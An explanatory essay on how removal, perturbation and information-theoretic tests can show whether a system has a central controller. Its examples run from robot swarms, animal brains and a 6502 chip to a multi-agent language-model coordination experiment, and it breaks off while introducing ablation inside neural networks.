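Leaderless swarms, such as the drones in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, can also recover, so recovery alone does not prove that a swarm has standby leaders. What distinguishes a line of successors is that the effect of removing a robot depends on the position it holds at the time:

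| Robots removed | Leader with successors | Local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, the leader or suspected leader | A dip, then recovery | Little change |
| Robot 2, while robot 1 is still there | Little change | Little change |
| Robot 2, after it has replaced robot 1 | A dip, then recovery | Little change |
| Robots 1 and 2 together | A dip, then recovery only if a third robot can take over | Little change |

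The second and third rows make the most useful comparison because they involve the same robot. If losing robot 2 matters only after robot 1 has gone, either robot 2's role has changed or the swarm simply copes less well with each loss. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter should also remove robot 1, wait, and then remove an ordinary robot instead of robot 2.

The robot removed for comparison has to be an ordinary robot of the same type as the suspected brain, because a flying robot can be hard to replace even if it isn't the brain. In trials with real robots, losing a flying robot cut off some of the ground robots below it in the tree, because they relied on the flying robots to see.

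The experimenter also has to work out which robot has taken over. In this swarm the successor is known from the design, but in others identifying it may take another experiment. *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) describes a robot that interacts with a swarm and estimates which member is the leader. In one test with seven robots, it gave the true leader a probability of 93%. When two followers disappeared from its view, that probability fell to 40.7% before recovering. An experimenter who named the successor straight after a removal could easily pick the wrong robot.

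The new brain also needs time to gather information. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), which uses the same design, reports that information takes at most $n + 1$ time steps to reach the brain, where $n$ is the depth of the tree. For a tree of depth four, the experimenter should wait at least five steps after the swarm has reorganised before testing how well the new brain leads.

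Zhu and colleagues' main measure of error would not be enough for such a test. It compares each robot's distance from the brain with its target distance, so the brain's own error is always zero. If a new brain led the swarm the wrong way in perfect formation, every robot's error would be zero. Their trials also required the swarm to reach a destination, and a removal test should record where the swarm goes too.

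Links can have backups too. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, which builds on the same design, robots set up backup message paths before a fault occurs. Cutting one link might then have no effect even if the robots depend completely on the brain's instructions, so the experimenter would have to cut the backup paths at the same time.

Leadership can also change without any removal. When Zhu and colleagues' robots reached a wall with two openings, those that could see an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. Removing the brain after the vote could therefore mean removing a different robot than before it.

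At any moment, then, the swarm has a central controller, but local rules determine which robot it is. Removing robots one after another tests whether the swarm needs a particular robot. An experimenter could test whether it needs a brain at all by turning off the rules that let robots replace a brain or merge their groups, and then removing the brain. Each robot directly below it should become the brain of its own branch, and the swarm should split into one group per branch.

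## Why a result can point the wrong way

Suppose the robot that controls a swarm also carries its only battery charger. Removing that robot would eventually stop the others, but so would removing the charger alone. Problems like this can lead an experimenter to the wrong conclusion even after choosing good comparison removals, testing the parts in combination and measuring the right behaviour.

### Parts that a behaviour needs but that control nothing

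Neuroscientists call a part *instructive* if it supplies information that a behaviour uses, and *permissive* if the behaviour needs the part but does not get information from it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a brain region that only provides steady background activity, which keeps another region sensitive enough to do its job. A robot's battery is also permissive. Even an instructive part may not be in control, as with the telephone operator in the taxi office.

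In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation accurate down to each transistor, they removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Their paper gives the number of transistors whose removal stopped all three games and the number whose removal stopped none. Communications of the ACM gives the counts for one game and for two.

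| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

Removing a transistor may stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games, but that doesn't make it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Presumably Donkey Kong used the operation while starting up and the other two games did not.

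This can easily happen with only three games. Suppose a third of all games use a certain circuit when they start. The chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games needs it is

$$3 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

so nearly half of such circuits would look specialised. With 30 games, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. If a part's apparent speciality disappears as the experimenter adds more behaviours, it was never a speciality. Testing more behaviours would also help with the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing, since some other game, or a later stage of the same one, might need them.

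As a further remedy, Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single function. If the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, the removals would have been easier to interpret. They admit that this is very hard with a brain, because even simple behaviours use many of its functions at once.

The game's program, which is stored in memory outside the processor, determines whether the chip plays Donkey Kong or Pitfall. Removing transistors could not have revealed this. A replacement test does, because swapping the program changes the game, while swapping a transistor for an identical one changes nothing. To test whether a part is permissive, the experimenter can hold its output constant, as in the mice whose *Bmal1* activity no longer cycled, and see whether the behaviour continues.

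### A crawler with a known controller

In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) found that a simulated crawler coped better with damage under central control than under distributed control. People often expect the opposite, so they take robustness as a sign of distributed control. The researchers chose the crawler's architecture. Its body is a row of suckers (12 in the version they studied most closely) joined by springs. A wave of contraction travels along the body from tail to head, whatever the suckers do. Each sucker can grip the floor or let go. If they all do so at random, the crawler rocks back and forth and gets nowhere, so it had to learn when to grip, by trial and error, with forward speed as its reward.

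In the distributed version, each sucker learned its own rule and could sense only whether the springs next to it were compressed or stretched. In the fully centralised version, a single control centre received the state of all 11 springs and set all 12 suckers. It had to learn a value for every combination of spring states and sucker settings:

$$2^{11} \times 2^{12} \approx 8.4 \text{ million}$$

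An ordinary sucker in the distributed version had eight values to learn. An intermediate version had two centres, each with six suckers and 2,048 values to learn. Before any damage, the crawler with one centre was about 17% faster than the distributed one.

To test robustness, the researchers picked a random sucker at every time step and made it grip or let go at random, while the others behaved as they had learned to. This slowed the centralised crawlers by less than 10% and the distributed ones by about 20%. The researchers also made one particular sucker fail all the time. Losing the head sucker reduced speed the most, by 60% in the fully distributed crawler but by less than 20% in the one with two centres.

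Someone who did not know the architecture could easily mistake each crawler for the other type. Failure of the head sucker is disastrous for the distributed crawler, as we'd expect if it were a controller, while the centralised crawler seems to have no such critical part. But the head sucker sends no commands. It matters mechanically, because it can grip when its only spring drags it backwards. When the researchers made the wave shorter than the body, the head was no longer the most important sucker. This suggests a useful check, which is to see whether a different part becomes critical when the mechanics change but the control rules stay the same.

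Gagliardi and Seminara suggest that centralised crawlers are more robust because each sucker's action depends on the state of many springs. A fault next to a sucker in the distributed crawler can change everything that sucker senses, but a control centre still receives its other signals. The centralised crawler also had more good ways to crawl. Of the 500 solutions the researchers stored for the single centre, 116 were the best one and the other 384 were only slightly slower. The distributed crawler had fewer alternatives, and some of them hardly moved.

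These tests don't measure what happens when a controller fails, because only suckers failed. If the centralised crawler's only control centre started to issue random commands, all 12 suckers would grip at random, and the crawler would make no progress on average. A centrally controlled system can therefore keep working after losing some of its parts, yet fail when its controller does. The brittle star robot also kept walking after losing arms, but its central command was intact. Experimenters should report robustness to losing parts separately from robustness to controller failure.

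Even the distributed crawler gets its wave of contraction from a single source. Without the wave, the springs would come to rest and no pattern of gripping would move the body. The source is not a central controller, because it receives no input from the suckers, but removing it would stop every version of the crawler.

### Silencing a part too suddenly

How an experimenter removes a part can matter as much as which part it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied rats that had learned to press a lever in a particular pattern. When the researchers injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, the rats could no longer produce the pattern. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, one injection accidentally damaged a rat's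 motor cortex, and the team then destroyed that part of it permanently with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly. The researchers found the same difference between temporary and permanent removal in more rats.

The team found that silencing a brain region called Nif in zebra finches ruined their courtship songs because it suddenly disrupted HVC, a connected region that birds need for singing. After permanent damage to Nif, the disruption to HVC faded within days, and the song recovered in parallel. Suddenly silencing a region can therefore disrupt a behavior that the animal can soon recover without that region.

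Silencing can also have unintended effects. Watkins de Jong, Mohagheghi Nejad and colleagues (2023), in *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3*, used light to inhibit neurons in the hippocampus and found that some fired more. Recording from the target and its neighbours during the test is therefore safer than assuming that the target is silent.

Waiting for a system to settle before testing it can also mislead, because slow recovery can hide a part's role. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for about two months, then recovered. An experimenter who first tested the birds after three months would have heard normal singing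 and might have concluded that those neurons had never mattered. Recovery also does not prove that a part was only permissive. *Methods matter* (2018) describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

An experimenter can help separate these explanations by letting half the animals practise after the removal and keeping the other half away from the task. The rat that pressed the lever correctly without practice probably had the skill stored elsewhere all along. Quintana and colleagues describe mice that lost the part of the cortex that receives signals from their whiskers. The mice regained their performance on a whisker task within about two days, but this depended on experience, so they may have been learning to use another region.

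#### Silencing a region, leaving it silent, then silencing it again

Quintana and colleagues propose a three-stage test, which they tried on the primary visual cortex of 13 mice that had to detect faint patterns.

1. The researchers silenced the region with light on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They kept the region silenced throughout each day's session, for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
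3. They went back to silencing it on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first full day.

If the visual cortex were only permissive, any region that depended on it should have adjusted during the second stage, and silencing the visual cortex in the third stage should have had little effect. But the deficit returned, which suggests that mice normally use information from the visual cortex and use another region only when they have to.

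The visual cortex worked normally between sessions, so any adjustment could have worn off overnight. If it had, the mice should have started each session in the second stage badly, but they scored about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This is good evidence against a slow adjustment. However, a fifth of a session was about 11 minutes, so an adjustment that took only a minute or two could have gone unnoticed.

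A bigger weakness is that prolonged light reduced activity in the visual cortex by only about 76%, so the mice may have learned to use what was left. Other mice whose visual cortex the team had destroyed also largely recovered, which makes this less likely, but their recovery was incomplete.

### Damage at a distance

In 1914, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow described what he called *diaschisis*, in which an injury to one part of the brain reduces activity in an undamaged part connected to it. This happens often enough after strokes that researchers study it in its own right. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (2025) notes that estimates of its prevalence vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently and scan patients at different times. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of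 focal damage* describes such remote effects as a drawback of having a highly connected brain.

An ablation can also kill distant cells. When Quintana and colleagues destroyed the visual cortex in mice, they later found far fewer neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends it visual signals, so the lasting deficit might have come from the thalamus. As a comparison, they destroyed an area of cortex that handles touch, which had a much smaller effect on vision. But that comparison only rules out surgery in general as the cause. Damage to the touch area probably wouldn't kill cells in the visual thalamus, so the comparison can't show how much of the deficit came from losing those cells.

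*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes several other ways for damage to spread. Surgery can cut nerve fibres that only pass through the target, or interrupt the blood supply to other regions. Cooling and drugs can leak into neighbouring tissue. For instance, researchers had often attributed the ability to locate sounds to the primary auditory cortex, but many of their methods probably also affected an adjacent area called the dorsal zone. One team found that cooling either area alone caused a smaller deficit than cooling both together.

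Some toxins kill cell bodies but spare the fibres passing through, and reversible silencing lets connected regions work normally between sessions. The most direct way to check whether a removal affects connected regions is to measure their activity before and after it. If the activity changes, the experimenter has evidence that the parts are integrated, but still does not know whether the removed part was directing the others or only keeping them active.

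Strokes add a statistical problem, because they damage some regions together more often than others. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, found that the usual method, which tests each small piece of the brain separately, can put a function in the wrong place. Suppose an ability requires regions A and B but not C. Of 100 patients, 30 have damage to A and C, 30 have damage to B and C, and 40 have damage elsewhere. The 60 patients with damage to C have all lost the ability.

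| Region | Patients with damage there who lost the ability | Patients without damage there who lost the ability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 |
| B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 |
| C | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

Region C fits the data perfectly, although it is the only one of the three regions that is not necessary for the ability. Mah and colleagues recommend analysing all the regions together, but here that would also fail unless some patients had damage to C alone.

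### In defence of removal

Despite these problems, *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (2018) argues for continuing to remove parts rather than just recording what they do. It claims that no other whole-brain method is as good at showing that a behaviour needs a particular region. Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but it may be active without contributing anything. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) makes a similar case, with the caveat that if damage to a region impairs an ability, damage elsewhere may impair it too.

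Otchy and colleagues compared sudden silencing with permanent lesions and showed that silencing can mislead. Because this criticism itself relies on removal, it is a reason to use more than one kind of removal rather than to abandon them all. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, say that such experiments are especially hard to interpret when functions are spread over large networks. The question of central control is most interesting in those same systems.

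When a part is removed, the survival of a behaviour is easier to trust as a result than its loss. The neuroscientist Paul Grobstein, quoted in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023), argued that lesions can show that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary. If a behaviour survives the complete removal of a part, the remaining parts must be able to produce it, whether or not they did so before. Surgery, shock and remote damage usually make performance worse, so they are more likely to cause a false loss than a false survival.

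The 2023 review argues that Grobstein went too far and that researchers can infer that a region is necessary if the deficit does not change over time and the same damage has the same effect in everyone. But it also notes that in people, the injuries that cause lasting deficits tend to be very large, which makes it hard to tell which part of the damage was responsible.

### Trying the test on a known system

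An experimenter can find out how often a test goes wrong by trying it on systems whose control is already known. Jonas and Kording recommend computer chips for this, since researchers can record everything that happens in them and remove any part cleanly. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, his page about the project, Jonas explains that without such a system, neuroscientists need suitable data to tell whether their methods of analysis work, but need working methods to tell whether their data are suitable.

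Some researchers have criticised the comparison between brains and chips. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to work out a chip does not mean a whole field with decades to develop specialised tools would fail to work out the brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have far more redundancy than chips, and their connections change whenever an animal learns.

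These differences are real, but redundancy and learning generally make removal tests harder to interpret, so a method's failure on a chip still counts against it. Lewicki's objection is stronger. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they tested a naive use of the methods. They also wanted to know how the chip computes, which an experimenter doesn't need to know to find out whether one part directs the rest.

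For that narrower question, the crawler may be a better model than the chip. An experimenter could build simulations with the same body and different kinds of control, then ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to run the removal test. Suppose the colleague reports a central controller in 18 of 20 centralised systems, but also in 6 of 20 distributed ones. A report of a controller would then favour central control by

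$$\frac{18/20}{6/20} = 3$$

or 3 to 1, which is useful but far from conclusive. A report of no controller would favour distributed control by 7 to 1 (14/20 divided by 2/20). These odds apply to the real system only if the simulations resemble it in the ways that matter.

The known system therefore needs the same features that might mislead the experimenter in the real one. Gagliardi and Seminara's crawler did not learn any further after a sucker failed, so it could not show how a slow recovery might hide a part's role. A robot swarm with robots that can replace its leader would be better practice for spotting a takeover. The game-playing network that Fakhar and Hilgetag studied would be better practice for spotting cases where cutting one connection does more harm than removing the whole neuron.

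## Disturbing a system without removing parts

Many problems with removal tests arise because the rest of the system has to work without the missing part. A nudge, a contradictory instruction or a late message leaves every part in place, so the experimenter sees something closer to normal operation and can repeat the test many times. However, small effects are harder to distinguish from the system's ordinary variation.

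| Test | If there is a central controller | If the parts follow local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge an ordinary part | The others ignore it, or respond only after the controller has reacted | The effect spreads outwards from the nudged part |
| Nudge the suspected controller | The whole group responds | The effect is no bigger than for any other part in a similar position |
| Give parts conflicting information | One choice, wherever in the group the information is | One choice if the links are strong enough, otherwise a split |
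| Delay messages to and from the suspect | Everyone responds late | Only routes through that part slow down |
| Delay messages between other parts | No change, if the controller has its own links to everyone | The effect spreads more slowly, and the group may oscillate or split |

### Nudging one part and timing the effect

Suppose ten robots stand in a line, and a message takes 1 second to pass from one robot to the next. The experimenter turns robot 7 to the left. If every robot copies its neighbours, robots 6 and 8 turn after 1 second and robot 10 after 3. If robot 1 is the controller and the others relay news of the turn without acting on it, the news takes 6 seconds to reach robot 1. Robot 1's order then takes another 7 seconds to reach robot 8, which turns after 13 seconds.

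The turn starts beside whichever robot the experimenter nudged if the robots follow local rules, but always beside robot 1 if control is central. The experimenter has to nudge several robots, one at a time, because nudging only robot 1 would make the turn spread from there in either case.

The timings also need checking. Attanasi and colleagues tested whether the delays between birds in the starling flocks added up. If one bird turned 20 milliseconds before a second, and the second 15 before a third, the first should have turned 35 before the third. On average, the delays did add up. The team also checked whether the birds were all reacting to something they had sensed at once. If so, many birds should have started turning together, but the first five to turn were close to one another, and no farther apart in large flocks than in small ones.

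Geiß, Kroy and Holubec (2022), in *Signal propagation and linear response in the delay Vicsek model*, disturbed a simulated flock of 30 agents that has no controller. Each agent takes the average direction of all the agents within a fixed distance. They turned one agent by about 57 degrees and then let it follow the same rule as the rest, and the flock soon settled. When they instead forced one agent to keep turning, the flock followed only if the turn was slow, and the agent always left the flock in the end. A brief disturbance therefore tests how a group passes on a signal, while a sustained one tests whether a member that ignores the others can still lead them.

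### Giving parts conflicting information

Suppose the experimenter tells five robots that their charger is on the left and the other five that it is on the right. If all ten go the same way, the group can settle a conflict, but it could do that with or without a controller. Repeating the trial, with a random choice each time of which robots are told what, is more informative. If the group goes where robot 1's information points 20 times in a row, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a million.

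A central controller has to gather information, but robot 1 might still not be using the other robots' information. To test for this, the experimenter can tell robot 2 whether the charger is on the same side as a lamp, and tell robot 3 which side the lamp is on. A group that reliably finds the charger must have combined the two facts.

Conflicts can also change the system. *Synchronization of complex human networks* describes an experiment in which researchers controlled which violinists heard whom and with what delay. In some trials, the players formed a ring, each linked to two neighbours. *One-way dependent clusters and stability of cluster synchronization in directed networks* models the players as repeating a phrase about every four seconds. With a two-second delay, two neighbours would hear each other in step if they played half a phrase apart. Six players can do this by alternating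 around the ring, but five cannot, because two neighbours would always be playing the same part of the phrase.

Rings with an even number of players settled into an alternating pattern and adjusted their tempo as the delay grew. In rings with an odd number, players first began to ignore one of their neighbours, cutting links that the experimenters meant to keep, and then adjusted their tempo. Experimenters who give conflicting information to people, or to agents that can choose what to attend to, should therefore check which links still have any influence.

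### Delaying messages and slowing parts

A delay leaves a message's content intact, unlike the false messages that experimenters can inject into a team of AI agents. Geiß and colleagues made simulated agents respond to their neighbours' earlier headings. Among stationary agents, a turn spread by one interaction distance per time step when there was no delay, but advanced mainly on every second step when the delay was one step. In moving flocks, however, the time to settle after a nudge increased only by the length of one delay, no matter how many agents the signal had to pass through. Multiplying the delay by the number of links can therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

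The delay also produced an echo. By the time the neighbours reacted to the nudged agent, it had already come back into line with them, and their late reaction disturbed it again. An agent held to a fixed course produced no echo. An echo therefore suggests that the nudged part responds to the others. A leader that does not respond to the others would not produce one, but a controller that gathers information from them might.

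Experimenters can slow down a part itself as well as its messages. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* describes an experiment on HVC, a brain region that songbirds need for singing, and RA, a region that receives signals from HVC. Cooling HVC stretched the whole song without changing its sounds, while cooling RA did not affect the timing. HVC is therefore the better candidate for setting the tempo.

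Later work on canaries complicated this. In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, researchers cooled HVC in seven males. Cooling by up to 5°C stretched the songs, but further cooling broke many of the complex syllables into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* argues that commands flowing only downwards from HVC cannot explain the breaks, and proposes a loop in which other regions also send signals back to HVC. Slowing one part of such a loop could slow the whole song even if no single part set the tempo.

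### Measuring information in recordings

Researchers can also look for dependence between parts in recordings of their behavior, with or without a disturbance. The *mutual information* between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. Parts have *synergy* if together they carry information that none of them carries alone.

The standard example is XOR, a rule that takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each bit. Someone who knows only one bit still has a 50% chance of guessing the output, so each bit alone carries no information about it. Someone who knows both bits knows the output, so together they carry one full bit. The robots looking for their charger had to solve the same problem. The opposite of synergy is overlap, which is information that several parts each carry. (Information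 theorists call this redundancy.)

Neveln, Tirumalai and Sponberg (2019), in *Information-based centralization of locomotion in animals and robots*, used mutual information to measure centralisation in running cockroaches. They recorded the electrical spikes in one leg muscle and filmed all six legs, for 2,982 strides by 17 animals. Then they compared two quantities:

$$I_{\text{CENT}} = I_G - I_L$$

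$I_G$ is the mutual information between the spikes and the average movement of all six legs, and $I_L$ is the mutual information between the spikes and the movement of the muscle's own leg. Subtracting $I_L$ from $I_G$ cancels any overlap between the two. A system is called centralised if the result is positive.

The measure was positive in the cockroaches, so a muscle in one leg carried more information about the whole animal's movement than about that leg's movement. This depended on the timing of the spikes. When the researchers only counted spikes, the muscle carried slightly more information about its own leg. The result was the same for slow and fast strides, although biologists had reasons to expect it to change with speed in either direction. Fast running leaves less time for signals to travel between the legs, but it may need tighter coordination.

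Neveln and colleagues' measure of centralisation is closer to a measure of integration, so this result does not mean that a cockroach has a central controller. They first tried the measure on six simulated oscillators, one for each leg, which all followed the same rule for adjusting to the others. They gave one oscillator a pulse of random strength and compared how much information its own response and the average response carried about the pulse. The measure was negative when the oscillators had no links and became positive as the links grew stronger, though no single oscillator controlled the others.

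They also measured a four-legged robot whose front and rear legs affected each other only through its body. The result was always negative, but it changed when they moved two weights along the robot without changing the control program.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

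In Riedl's example, ten agents' guesses must add up to 55. The total is 50 if they all guess 5 and 60 if they all guess 6, and agents that all follow the same strategy can alternate between the two indefinitely. To succeed, some have to behave differently from others, for example with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range.
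- The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt included a persona and also asked agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

The main score was

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+\ell}) - \big[\, I(X_{1,t}; V_{t+\ell}) + \dots + I(X_{n,t}; V_{t+\ell}) \,\big]$$

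Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ (the total minus the target), and $X_{k,t}$ is the difference between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. There were $n = 10$ agents, and the prediction was $\ell = 1$ round ahead. The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its next error. The term in brackets is the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that error by itself. A positive score means the group's error predicts more than all the separate predictions added together.

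#### What the shuffles rule out

A score can be positive even if the agents have no effect on one another. Suppose two independent agents each toss a coin, show the result for many rounds, then toss again. Let $V$ be whether the two coins match. $V$ almost always stays the same from one round to the next, so its current value predicts its next value well, but neither coin alone carries any information about it. The score is therefore close to 1 bit.

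Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, so the totals stay the same but no agent keeps a consistent role. The other disrupts timing, and the paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts the agents' records in time, so each agent keeps its own pattern but is no longer aligned with the others, but according to the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks and reorders them for all agents together.

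In the coin example, shifting one agent's record would hardly change the score, which correctly indicates that the agents are independent. But reordering blocks would break up the long runs and lower the score, so the real record would seem to contain synergy between agents that never interacted. Riedl reduced this risk by first removing time trends from each agent's guesses.

#### What the groups did

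| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main score above shuffled records | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The very small p-values for the main score come from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score on their own, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The median score, after subtracting the shuffled scores, was 0.07, and at least a quarter of the groups scored below zero. The effect was therefore small, and a single group's score is weak evidence about that group.

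Riedl regards the theory-of-mind groups as the best coordinated, though their main score was the weakest. Their agents developed the most distinct habits, and these were the only groups in which three agents' guesses together predicted what the group would do next. But the best pair of agents predicted this about as well as all three, so the coordination came mostly from agents aligning with one another.

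Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor overlap predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. Groups running the small Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 14% of their games, while groups running the other three models solved between 51% and 75%, depending on the prompt. Evidence for synergy varied with the model and the test. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in endless loops because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and they didn't realize that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess.

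### Objections to the score

All ten agents received the same feedback, which could make them act in related ways even without interacting. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which measures mutual information inside a language model, acknowledges that such measures cannot distinguish direct interaction from common input. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, raise a similar objection to another experiment in which language models seemed to develop shared conventions. They argue that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data.

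To account for shared feedback, Riedl simulated agents that search by halving the range and ignore one another. The scores stayed above zero after Riedl subtracted what these agents would have done. However, language models might respond to the feedback independently in some way other than halving the range. The feedback is both a signal that all the agents receive and the only link between them, since each guess affects the total that determines what the others are told. An experimenter could separate these two roles by playing the feedback from an old game to ten new agents, whose guesses would then have no effect on one another. If the score stayed the same, interaction would not be needed to explain it.

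The records are also short because the games end as soon as a group succeeds, and estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high. Riedl corrected for this and sorted each quantity into two levels, high and low. With three levels, the test for synergy between pairs gave opposite answers depending on the correction. When Riedl removed linear trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups failed (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of the simulated agents, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second test stricter. The experiments provide better evidence that some synergy exists than that any one prompt produces more of it.

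Overlap between agents also lowers the score. Suppose ten agents always guess alike, and any one guess is enough to predict whether the next total will be too high or too low. The group's error carries 1 bit about the next round, and so does each agent's guess, so the formula subtracts the same bit ten times and gives a score of 1 − 10 = −9. *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which introduced the score, warns of this. A positive score establishes synergy in the theory's sense, as *Greater than the parts* (2021) explains, but a negative one is inconclusive. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) proposes adding back the repeated subtractions, which would raise the score here from −9 to 0. Overlap may be why the theory-of-mind groups scored lowest, since their agents were the most closely aligned.

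Riedl can attribute differences in coordination to the three prompts because they were the only planned difference between the groups. But the score does not establish that synergy helped the groups succeed, and a separate analysis of that question narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept much of this criticism but defend the general approach. Information decomposition divides the information that a system's parts carry about an outcome into information that only one part has, information that parts share, and synergy. Researchers use "synergy" for different things, from a team outperforming its members to interactions inside a neural network. Riedl and Rosas argue that claims about synergy cannot be compared or properly disputed without a common definition. For them, behaviour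 is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

They also list what researchers should report, including the shuffles they used, how they measured overlap and whether another measure gives the same answer. They agree that a negative score is inconclusive and that synergy in a recording is not evidence of cause. To test for cause, they recommend removing parts or varying prompts at random. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, and experts disagree about how to measure overlap. Rosas also helped devise the score, so their assessment is not neutral. Their argument for a common definition is convincing, but it does not make the estimates from Riedl's short games more precise.

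### Synergy with and without a controller

Synergy may also be less remarkable than it sounds. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random systems and compared their synergy and overlap. In one common type with eight variables, fewer than one system in a thousand had more overlap than synergy. Liardi and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether synergy also dominates in real systems, which are not random.

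They also show that the balance between overlap and synergy depends on the wiring. Overlap dominates when one cause has many effects, and synergy dominates when many independent causes feed into one effect. A central controller fits both descriptions because it gathers information from many parts and sends instructions to many parts. Knowing whether overlap or synergy is larger would therefore not be enough to find one.

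*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (2022) argues that patterns involving many parts at once do not require a mechanism that joins many parts at once. According to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), different mechanisms can produce overlapping behaviour.

For example, suppose robots 1 and 2 each receive a random bit in every round, and all ten robots switch on a light if the bits differ. In one version, robot 3 collects both bits and sends the answer to the rest. In another, robots 1 and 2 display their bits, and every robot works out the answer for itself. A recording of the bits and lights could be identical in both versions and show one bit of synergy. This is evidence of integration, because every light depends on both bits, but it doesn't show whether robot 3 is in control. If the experimenter delays robot 3's messages,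 the other robots' lights will come on late in the first version but on time in the second.

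## Ablation inside a neural network

To test whether robot 3 is in charge, an experimenter has to work from outside, delaying its messages and watching the lights. In an artificial neural network, the experimenter can record every signal, change any one of them and run the same input again, but finding out what the signals mean is harder.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with many small components, such as neurons and attention heads. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to later ones. In the usual design, every component reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its output to it, and components in later layers read the result. Almost any component can therefore influence almost any later one, so reviewing the architecture does not narrow the search much here. A component's *activation* is the strength of its output on a particular input.

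Within one network, a central controller would be a small set of components whose state consistently controls many different behaviours. Suppose a model is cautious when it gives medical advice, investment tips and instructions for wiring a plug. One internal state might make it cautious in all three cases, or it may have learned three separate habits, each triggered by the words in the prompt. Its answers could be the same either way. But if one state is responsible, changing it should make all three kinds of answer less cautious together, whereas separate habits would have to be changed one at a time. To distinguish the two, researchers need to check more than one kind of answer.

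### Changing one activation

Take a tiny network that judges whether statements are true. Component A has an activation of 12 for true statements and 8 for false ones, which are equally common. Component B reads A and pushes against it:

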